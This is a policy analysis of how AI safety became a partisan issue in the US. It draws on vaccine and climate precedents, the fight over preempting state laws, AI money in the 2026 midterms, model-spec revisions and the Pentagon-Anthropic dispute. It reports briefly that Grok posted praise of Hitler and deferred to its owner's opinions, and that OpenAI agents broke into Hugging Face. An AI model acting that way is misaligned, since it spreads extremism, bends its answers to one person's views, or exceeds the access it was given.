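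*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) traces the difference to decisions by Merck, which makes the HPV vaccine Gardasil. Merck asked for fast-track approval, which regulators reserve for serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified, so the first approval covered only girls and women. Newspapers and magazines soon asked whether a shot for schoolgirls against a sexually transmitted disease would encourage promiscuity.

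Merck then campaigned for state laws requiring the vaccine. It paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives knew for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. It also contributed to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered schools to require the shot. Reporters discovered the payments, the Texas legislature overturned Perry's order before anyone had received a shot under it, and Merck ended its campaign.

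State legislatures normally let public health boards decide which vaccines to require, without a vote by politicians. The hepatitis B vaccine had gone through these boards, and groups on the religious right had said they would not oppose approval of the HPV vaccine as long as it was not made compulsory. If Merck had waited about three years, regulators would have approved the vaccine for boys too. Kahan and Landrum report a suggestion that Merck was hurrying to dominate the market before GlaxoSmithKline could sell a rival vaccine.

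*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) reports that only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV vaccine series by 2013. Hepatitis B vaccination stayed around 90% throughout the fight over the HPV vaccine.

Experiments support part of this explanation. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual choice tended to think the HPV vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, while people with more egalitarian views thought the opposite. Balanced information pushed the two groups further apart. But when both groups formed the same impression of what public health experts believed, they no longer disagreed. Kahan and Landrum infer that parents who first heard about the vaccine from their own paediatricians would have trusted them.

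With only two vaccines to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference came from Merck's lobbying, the girls-only approval or the age of the patients. A shot given only to girls, just before adolescence, draws attention to sex in a way that a shot for all babies doesn't. Hepatitis B can also pass from mother to child at birth, which gives parents a reason to vaccinate unrelated to their child's future sex life.

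### Hepatitis B became contested too

Working quietly through health boards protected the hepatitis B vaccine for more than thirty years, but this depended on politicians leaving the experts alone. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced every member of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. On 5 December the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the shot at birth for all babies and to let parents decide when the mother tests negative for the virus (CDC, *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine for Infants*, 2025).

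Several members argued that vaccination should be an individual right, according to Scientific American's *CDC Formally Drops Guidance for Universal Hepatitis B Shots at Birth*. Opponents of AI licensing make the same liberty argument. The members applied it to a vaccine that parents had accepted since 1991. A federal judge temporarily blocked the change in March 2026 (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*).

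Democrats have taken the opposing side on vaccines. In an October 2026 statement from the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus (CAPAC, 2026), Representative Grace Meng of New York attacked Kennedy's vaccine schedule, citing a study that projected an 83% rise in childhood hepatitis B infections.

Chatlani (2026), in *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply*, reports that the share of newborns vaccinated against hepatitis B within a day of birth fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% in June 2026. The decline began around 2023, so the committee's vote can't have started it, but general distrust of vaccines after the pandemic may have. Medical records don't list parents' politics, so we can't tell from these figures whether Republicans account for most of the decline.

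CAISI, the government's AI testing body, has a similar history. It survived the change of president, but Trump left it out of his June 2026 order. Technical bodies can keep a safeguard out of party politics for a long time, but they can't protect it from a president or cabinet secretary who wants to change it. A law that set the agency's duties would protect it better, but passing one would mean having the public fight that relying on technical bodies avoids.

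### What experiments could prevent or undo

Several experiments have tested whether people can resist party cues. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, summarize four of them, which had 8,558 human participants in all, before testing whether language models behave the same way. (They mostly don't.)

Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus asked people in 2013 about drilling for oil and about the DREAM Act, a proposal to give legal status to immigrants who had arrived as children. They varied the strength of the arguments and whether the parties appeared far apart. People moved towards their own party's position only when they heard that the parties were polarized, and they also rated the arguments for that position as stronger. When the parties seemed close together, people paid more attention to the quality of the arguments.

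This is encouraging for AI safeguards, because it suggests that a party's endorsement does limited damage until people see the issue as a fight between the parties. But the researchers split participants into 26 groups, one with only 44 people. If answers on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size would be about 0.7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

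Bolsen and Druckman (2015) studied ways to counter politicization. They asked people about fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas from rock, and about carbon nanotubes, tiny carbon cylinders with possible uses in energy. Scientific information about the benefits increased support, while material that politicized the science reduced it. Support recovered when the researchers warned people about politicized claims beforehand, corrected the claims afterwards, or encouraged people to form an accurate opinion.

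In an earlier experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, encouraging accuracy had less effect. They asked people about a 2007 energy law. Those who expected to justify their party loyalty agreed with their party more, but those who expected to justify their opinions answered much like the control group. This fits Tappin and McKay's later finding that information weakened party cues but effortful thinking alone did not. The topic may also matter, since few people have heard politicians criticize carbon nanotubes.

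Later tests of similar methods have produced modest results. *A preregistered replication of "Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change"* repeated a 2017 experiment that warned people in advance about misleading claims. With 792 participants, it reproduced some of the original findings but not others.

The largest test compared the ten most-cited strategies for persuading Americans about climate change. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that they worked. They then tested all ten on 13,544 people. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental groups.

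*How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that messages stressing scientific agreement were the most effective at increasing belief that the world has warmed over the past century. This fits Kahan's finding that people of different outlooks will trust experts if they agree about what the experts think. AI safety advocates would have trouble using the same message, because prominent AI researchers publicly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Advocates could honestly use it only for narrower claims on which experts agree.

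Other estimates are similar. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises climate campaigners, reports that the average message in climate persuasion experiments changed the minds of about 2.3% of people. An online campaign that showed Republicans videos by people they were likely to identify with strengthened several climate beliefs by a few points, according to Scimex.

A message that raises support by 4 points can't do much about a 50-point gap. Voelkel and colleagues also found that messages worked about equally well in both parties, so even a successful one would raise support without narrowing the gap. Preventing a gap makes much more sense than trying to close one, and prevention is still possible for AI testing, where the gap in the 2026 polls was near zero.

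Advocates can also cause the polarization they warn about. The Cultural Cognition Project, the research group that Kahan led at Yale, had people read a text that grouped vaccine refusal with other "anti-science" beliefs. The readers began to divide over vaccines along the same lines that already divided Americans over climate change. A campaign that treats opposition to AI safeguards as another case of Republican science denial could have the same effect, and so could a news story that describes outside testing as a Democratic cause when most Republicans support it.

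### How closely AI resembles either case

| | Climate change | COVID-19 | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the parties divided | Over more than a decade | Within months | Slowly on specific safeguards, faster on worry about AI |
| Who pays | Energy users, taxpayers, fossil fuel companies and their workers | People whose lives or businesses the rules disrupted | Mostly developers, chip companies and their investors |
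| Who has to act | Companies, governments and households | Nearly everyone | A small number of companies |
| Where industry stands | Fossil fuel companies mostly against limits, clean energy companies for them | Vaccine makers for vaccination, some closed businesses against restrictions | AI companies on both sides, and some have changed sides |
| How visible the harm is | Slow, and easy to mistake for ordinary bad weather | Daily death counts | Hacking incidents, but no mass casualties |

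The number of people who have to act matters most when applying these cases to AI. During the pandemic, people's opinions of the vaccine affected whether they took it. Most AI safeguards don't depend on individual voters' choices in this way. A Republican who distrusts outside testing or a Democrat who wants more of it can't personally change how much testing a model gets. Their opinions affect safety only if they influence an official or a company.

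We therefore can't use the Ohio and Florida study to estimate how many people might die because of a party split over AI. The harm would also be spread differently. People who refused the COVID-19 vaccine took on much of the risk themselves, but if a developer drops a test and its model helps someone make a pathogen, people in both parties will get sick. Researchers couldn't measure that harm by comparing Republicans with Democrats.

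Because so few companies are involved, AI safeguards could be sturdier or more fragile. A developer can keep testing its models while voters argue about safety. But a president who persuades five chief executives to stop could weaken safeguards more in a week than years of polarized opinion would. Refusals are more exposed to public opinion, because users choose which chatbot to use, and enough of them could reward a company for having fewer safeguards.

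AI safeguards should be easier to defend than climate policy because few voters would notice the cost of testing a model, whereas a carbon tax raises the price of petrol. This may help explain why large majorities of both parties support safety tests. But the Republicans in Campbell and Kay's study doubted the temperature forecast when they were only reading about a tax, not paying one. People can dislike a licence on principle even if it costs them nothing, so the low cost to voters protects a testing requirement better than it protects a licensing agency.

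Industry support can undermine the measure it is meant to help. Merck wanted more children to get a vaccine that prevented cancer, but its money made parents suspicious of the vaccine. AI companies that sponsor safety laws face the same risk, and opponents can cite Sacks's charge of regulatory capture to explain any lobbying that reporters uncover. Anthropic circulated its draft bill in Congress confidentially until Politico published it. Companies would probably help a safety law more by testifying openly for it than by paying other groups to promote it.

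COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and the parties still disagreed about vaccines while hospitals were full. This is strong evidence against relying on a visible disaster to end the political argument over AI safety, as some advocates expect one to. The 2026 hacking incidents were far less harmful than the pandemic, and the bipartisan Senate talks that followed them stalled. A disaster may create an opportunity to pass a law, but party leaders can still turn the response into a partisan fight.

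The parties split over masks quickly, which suggests that agreement on AI testing could disappear quickly too. The party gap over whether AI is moving too fast already widened in 2026. Support for specific safeguards has held up better, perhaps because voters have heard few party leaders argue about them.

That may change when Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, since their leaders will have more reason to discuss AI safety in detail and more power to advance it under their own names. If Merkley and Stecula are right, Republican voters would be most likely to turn against it then. Republican sponsors could weaken the signal that AI safety is a Democratic cause, but hardly any Republicans have sponsored the toughest bills.

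## Who breaks the party pattern, and what did the 2026 midterms show?

Few Republicans have sponsored the toughest AI bills, but in 2025 Republican rebels helped defeat a ban on state AI laws, the AI industry's biggest request of Congress. A year later, in a Florida congressional race, the industry's political network backed the Democrat, while a rival network that wants stronger safeguards backed the Republican. Neither event fits the pattern of Democrats favouring safeguards and Republicans opposing them.

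### Populists on the right and left

The best-known MAGA populists dislike AI for different reasons. Senator Josh Hawley talks mostly about children and workers. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, wants states to keep the power to protect children from chatbots and households from higher electricity bills. Steve Bannon objects to the power of the people who run the AI companies. "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade," he said in 2025, as quoted in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

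Some on the religious right also object to building superhuman AI at all. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Other Christians are less hostile. A group of ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate, but responsibly.

On the left, Bernie Sanders fears that a few billionaires will control AI and use it to replace workers. He and Bannon both called for more oversight of AI in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*).

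These people can more easily work together to stop something than to build something. Sanders wants a new federal agency with a seat in the cabinet, while DeSantis wants Washington to leave the states alone. Hawley and Bannon also can't share the left-wing populists' hope that Democrats will get the credit for standing up to the industry.

Even so, right-wing populists weaken Trump's party cue. Allen's theory is that people look to politicians for "social proof", and that Republicans such as Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, counter Trump's signal that technology executives are the good guys. The experiments on party cues make this plausible, since people followed their party most when they heard that the parties were far apart.

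### Democrats on the industry's side

Some Democrats side with the industry, as Gavin Newsom did when he vetoed California's SB 1047. By late October, pro-industry groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman, was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million.

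Josh Vlasto, who once advised the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, now speaks for the AI industry's largest political network. He argues that AI will create jobs and improve health care and education, and asks whether Americans would rather have the United States or China control it (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

Donations are an imperfect guide to what politicians believe, because donors also give to people they expect to win. Newsweek tried a more direct measure, using votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, where Republicans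 averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

The two parties can have similar averages for different reasons, and a senator who talks about safety may still vote against a binding rule. But if party is a weak predictor of a member's record on safety, then AI safety is less politically coded in Congress than the sponsor lists for the toughest bills suggest.

### The fight over state laws

Federal preemption, which overrides state laws on the same subject, has tested these alliances more than any other issue. The industry has a reasonable case for it. Developers release the same model in every state, so the strictest state can set the rules for the whole country, and a small company may struggle to follow many different laws. Whether preemption is a good idea depends on what would replace the state laws.

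In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill, then said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the ban would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children. Texas legislators normally meet every other year, so they would have had to wait two years to respond.

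Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They praised Trump's vision of American AI dominance but refused to support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". The letter gave Republican senators a way to oppose the provision without opposing Trump, much as the China label did for chip export rules.

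Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the Senate campaign for the ban, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the ban to five years and added some exemptions. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, then proposed removing the ban altogether, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

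Senators agreed less than that vote suggests. They had already realised that the ban would fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had rebelled before the outcome was clear, which is better evidence of a Republican split. The Democrat Chris Murphy later said the industry controlled Trump's White House, an argument that few of the Republicans who voted with him would have made.

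Republican leaders revived the ban that November and tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but again lacked the votes. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump linked preemption to his complaint about "woke AI" by singling out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false answers.

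DeSantis correctly objected that a president can't override state laws by executive order. Congress can override them and courts can strike them down, but an order can only direct federal agencies. Trump made a concession to the populists by asking his advisers to draft a federal law that would leave state protections for children in place.

By June 2026, supporters of preemption were offering concessions. Trahan and Obernolte's draft paired a three-year freeze on state laws with twice-yearly audits of the leading developers (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The offer didn't satisfy House Democrats, and Trahan has since given up on overriding stronger state laws.

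Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, when the dispute over Colorado's law was in court. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible. Any such standard will need Democratic votes from January, so a ban on state AI laws with no federal standard to replace them has little chance.

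### Who paid, and how much?

The preemption fight also helped turn AI into an election issue. In August 2025, investors and technology companies promised up to $200 million for new super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Four networks matter most for the results.

| Network | Main backers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states |
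| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to an associated nonprofit); Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) and some of its researchers | Binding safeguards, with support from both parties |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors; one of its leaders worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign | Defeat candidates it considers too close to the industry |

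Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its gift for elections. But a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work can still free up money for campaigns. The arrangement gave opponents another reason to suspect regulatory capture.

Published totals for AI super PAC spending differ, mostly because they count different things. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Gage gives $72.3 million, from a tracker run by the news site Transformer. A much larger figure, $250 million, includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of that to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

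Part of the remaining difference between the two trackers comes from one race. White counted $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, while Transformer counted $3.2 million, which accounts for $1.6 million of the $6.7 million gap.

Both sides spent more than $20 million, but the counts differ even on which side spent more. Gage reports $27.9 million from the tech right and $44.4 million from safety and left-populist groups. A few days before the election, Rouhandeh reported more than $29 million from pro-industry groups and $21 million from sceptics. Late spending can't explain most of that difference, because Public First had already spent about $15 million on one New York race in June. Rouhandeh probably classified some groups differently.

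### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was running for Congress in a crowded Democratic primary in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety requirements for large AI developers. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was far from being the front-runner. Vlasto portrayed him as a tool of the effective altruism movement, and Bores used the attack to present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared.

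Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, bringing the two networks' total to about $23 million, though Sledge's count is $21.3 million. In total, outside groups spent more than $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the election.

Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The industry therefore defeated one critic without getting a friendlier congressman. Safety advocates can't claim a success either, since their candidate lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Because both men were Democrats who favoured AI safeguards, we can learn almost nothing from the race about whether voters want safeguards.

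### Wins and losses in November

Both main networks spent much less after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

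Wins in safe seats are weak evidence of a network's influence, because the candidate would probably have won anyway. The table lists the more informative results, but it also includes Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won in safely Democratic San Francisco.

| Network | Candidates who won | Candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (supported) | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate; Aaron Flint, Montana; Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina (all Republicans) |
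| Public First, Democratic arm (supported) | Manny Rutinel, Colorado; Brian Poindexter, Ohio; Bob Brooks, Pennsylvania; Scott Wiener, California | None in this group |
| Public First, Republican arm (supported) | Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Senate | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer, Texas; Rhett Marques, Alabama; Scott Singer, Florida |
| Guardrails Alliance (opposed) | None | Jon Husted, Ohio Senate; Flint; Buckhout; Jay Feely, Arizona (all Republicans); Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, California |
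| Tomorrow Together (opposed) | None | Husted; Roger Marshall, Kansas Senate; Juan Ciscomani, Arizona; Tom Barrett, Michigan; Derrick Van Orden, Wisconsin; Rob Bresnahan, Pennsylvania (all Republicans) |

Gage reports that the last two networks won all 11 of their contests. Husted appears on both lists, so they defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans.

Gage also says that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered, but it backed Moskowitz, who won by only about 5 points in a race that Sataua counts as competitive. This was the Florida race in which the usual party roles were reversed. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 to help Moskowitz, and Public First's Republican arm spent $857,000 to help his opponent, Singer.

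### A Democratic wave explains most of it

Democrats made large gains in the 2026 midterms, flipping more than 40 House seats, at least seven Senate seats and five governorships, including Texas and Ohio. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026), written the morning after, listed Kansas and South Carolina among the Senate gains.

The Democrat won every contest in the table between a Democrat and a Republican, whichever network was paying, so party alone would have predicted those results. Among the Republicans, Singer lost with safety money and Flint with industry money. Among the Democrats, Rutinel won with safety money and Moskowitz with industry money.

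The two exceptions are weak evidence. Gomez was a Democrat in a heavily Democratic part of Los Angeles, and one defeat can't establish a pattern. Ricketts faced an independent, Dan Osborn. Public First spent about $274,000 on Ricketts, while the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against Osborn, so Public First can claim little credit for Ricketts's win.

Another widely quoted result has the same problem and also combines crypto and AI spending. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November, at a cost of $74.7 million. But the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, from winning Husted's Senate seat in Ohio, so most of that money had little to do with AI.

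In Newsweek's scorecard, 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had pro-AI records. This is evidence that those records hurt them only if Republicans who kept their seats were less likely to have such records. Republicans in swing districts may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways. A fairer test would take districts that were equally Republican before the election and see whether the party's vote share fell more where its candidate was pro-AI.

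Anger about AI may have contributed to the wave, so the wave doesn't prove that AI had no effect. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, the question combined AI with data centres, and voters could call several issues major. Smith writes that AI was rarely the headline issue on the campaign trail.

### Data centres are a different complaint

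Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres.

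These votes are better evidence of what people want than the candidates' results, because voters were deciding about data centres directly. They also crossed party lines. In an October poll in Ohio, which Trump carried by 11 points in 2024, 71% of respondents supported a temporary ban on new data centres. But communities with a project nearby, or an active campaign against one, were more likely to hold a vote, so those that voted were not a random sample of the country.

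Complaints about data centres mostly concerned water, noise, land and electricity prices, which have little to do with whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. People who want a data centre moved may still be happy to use the chatbot it runs. A town that bans a data centre doesn't require anyone to test a model, and the company may build elsewhere. If enough towns banned them, a shortage of computing power could slow AI development. Some safety advocates would welcome that, but it would be a side effect.

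Candidates found the issue useful because voters already understood it. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and beat her by 51.1% to 46.7%. Husted had helped bring data centres to Ohio as lieutenant governor. He later changed position and sponsored a bill to stop them from raising household electricity bills, but still lost.

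Democrats also gained a reputation on the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, wants candidates to campaign on this, so the exact figure may not be reliable. But a Democratic advantage is consistent with the gap between the parties' records in Congress. Opposition to data centres could become a Democratic position among politicians even while many Republican voters share it, and "regulating AI" could become labelled Democratic by association.

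### What may happen to the party pattern

Republicans backed by Public First did badly, but those backed by Leading the Future did no better in competitive races, so the losses don't show that supporting safeguards hurt them. Republican politicians may still conclude that it did. Nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together helped to defeat were also Republicans, which makes it easier to describe AI safety money as Democratic money.

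The losses also change who will be in Congress. Wiener, a Democrat known for a safety bill, will be there, but most of the Republicans who might have joined him will not. Mike Rogers, who had called in September for slowing AI development, lost the Senate race in Michigan. A pro-AI group had spent about $1 million to help him, so some of this money only loosely followed candidates' views on safety. With fewer Republicans in Congress, safety bills have fewer possible Republican sponsors, even if voters' views on testing haven't changed.

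Republicans who survived have a reason to move the other way, since none of them will want a nickname like Graham's. But they could distance themselves from the industry by opposing a data centre at home, without supporting any rule on models. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, has said that technology executives will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Democrats hold those hearings without Republican partners, voters will hear about AI safety mainly from one party, as they did about climate change before the Republican backlash.

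## Has politics changed what developers let their models do?

Since early 2025, the largest American developers have made their models discuss politics more readily. Over the same period, they made it harder to get help with a biological weapon, and bereaved parents' lawsuits pushed them to be stricter with children. Politics probably explains part of the change in political discussion and little of the other two. The government's most direct attempt to loosen a company's limits was the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic. Anthropic kept its limits, but the campaign shifted the company's military work to firms that had accepted looser terms.

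Political pressure can affect a model in several ways. A government customer can write conditions into a contract, as Trump's order on "woke AI" requires for federal purchases. A company may fear an investigation or the loss of other business. Customers complain about refusals, and some of these complaints are political. An owner may also want the model to reflect his views. Contract conditions can be proved if the contract can be obtained, and owners often announce what they want. Fear is harder to prove, because a company that acts out of fear has good reason to give a different explanation.

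### Fewer refusals on political questions

OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec on 12 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office and the day after Vance's speech in Paris. ICAI's *OpenAI Updates Model Specifications Amid Shifts in Tech Policies* reports that the document grew from 10 pages to 63, and links the revision to the technology industry's response to the new administration. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's statement that refusing to discuss a topic is "itself a form of agenda". Conservatives had been making a similar complaint about chatbots for two years. The revised spec still prohibited models from giving detailed instructions for building a bomb.

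OpenAI cited outside feedback and its own research as its reasons, and didn't mention the change of government. It said its models now followed the Spec much better than its best system of May 2024, and credited most of the improvement to better training rather than the new rules.

OpenAI could hardly have written the 63-page Spec in three weeks, even though the timing looks political. It may have started after the November election, or earlier, since the first version, from May 2024, already included a rule against trying to change users' minds. Many users with no interest in politics had also complained about needless refusals.

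OpenAI reorganized the Spec again on 29 October 2026, five days before the midterms. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), it set out five values, with faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and removed much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI said that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision has no obvious partisan content, and OpenAI had enough reason to rewrite its rules about what people intend because its agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier.

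Meta was more openly political. When it released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it wrote that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and blamed the text available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said the new models gave answers with a strong political lean about as often as Grok, and about half as often as Llama 3.3.

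Jim Jordan wrote to Meta about AI and censorship 23 days before it released Llama 4. Meta used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk sells as the opposite of "woke", as its standard of comparison, and that choice is hard to explain without politics. The drop in refusals is easier to explain, because Meta was already moving in this direction when Joe Biden was president. It had advertised fewer mistaken refusals with Llama 3 in April 2024.

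### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk's views clearly shaped Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Musk publicly complained about particular answers from Grok and promised to fix them. In early July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

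xAI deleted the posts, removed the instruction and apologised four days later. It blamed a faulty update, live for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users and had brought back old instructions, including one that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This explanation is technical, but somebody at xAI had written those instructions, and their purpose was political. Users also noticed that month that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering a contested question. xAI said it hadn't intended this and changed the instructions.

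*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (New York Times, 2025) measured the effect of xAI's changes using 41 political questions written by the research organisation NORC. Between May and July, Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. They moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion, so even an owner with clear political aims can't reliably make a model's answers match them.

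xAI kept its government business after the Hitler posts. That same month, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

### Companies grade their own neutrality

Both OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in the months after Trump signed his order on "woke AI". OpenAI published its test eleven weeks after the order, in October 2025, and reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any sign of bias. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people mostly ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and computer code, so nearly all the answers counted were not political. The later GPT-5.5 also treated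 the two sides unevenly in the test by Phan and colleagues.

Anthropic followed with its own test on 13 November, a month after David Sacks had accused it of seeking regulatory capture. It gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair seeking the same kind of help from opposite political sides, and had a Claude model grade the answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and GPT-5 89%. Llama 4 scored 66% and refused 9% of the requests, while Meta had claimed a refusal rate of under 2%. But Meta and Anthropic used different prompts, and Anthropic was grading a competitor.

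Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so the training can't have been a response to Trump's second term. The decision to publish its test results may have been, since agencies were about to ask vendors for evidence of neutrality. Russell Vought's guidance, issued four weeks after Anthropic's test, let agencies request this kind of result.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

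Anthropic was even-handed about abortion but was still called "woke" over weapons. Its dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is unusually well documented because Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California laid out the facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the military than for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

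These two limits were terms in a contract, not refusals by the model. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets without a person, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

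On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The dispute was therefore mostly about who should decide which uses are allowed.

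Hegseth had a serious case, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not a company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a supplier won't raise objections during an operation. The Pentagon cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports, the operation was the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Amodei assured officials that the company had no objection, and the Pentagon identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the work.

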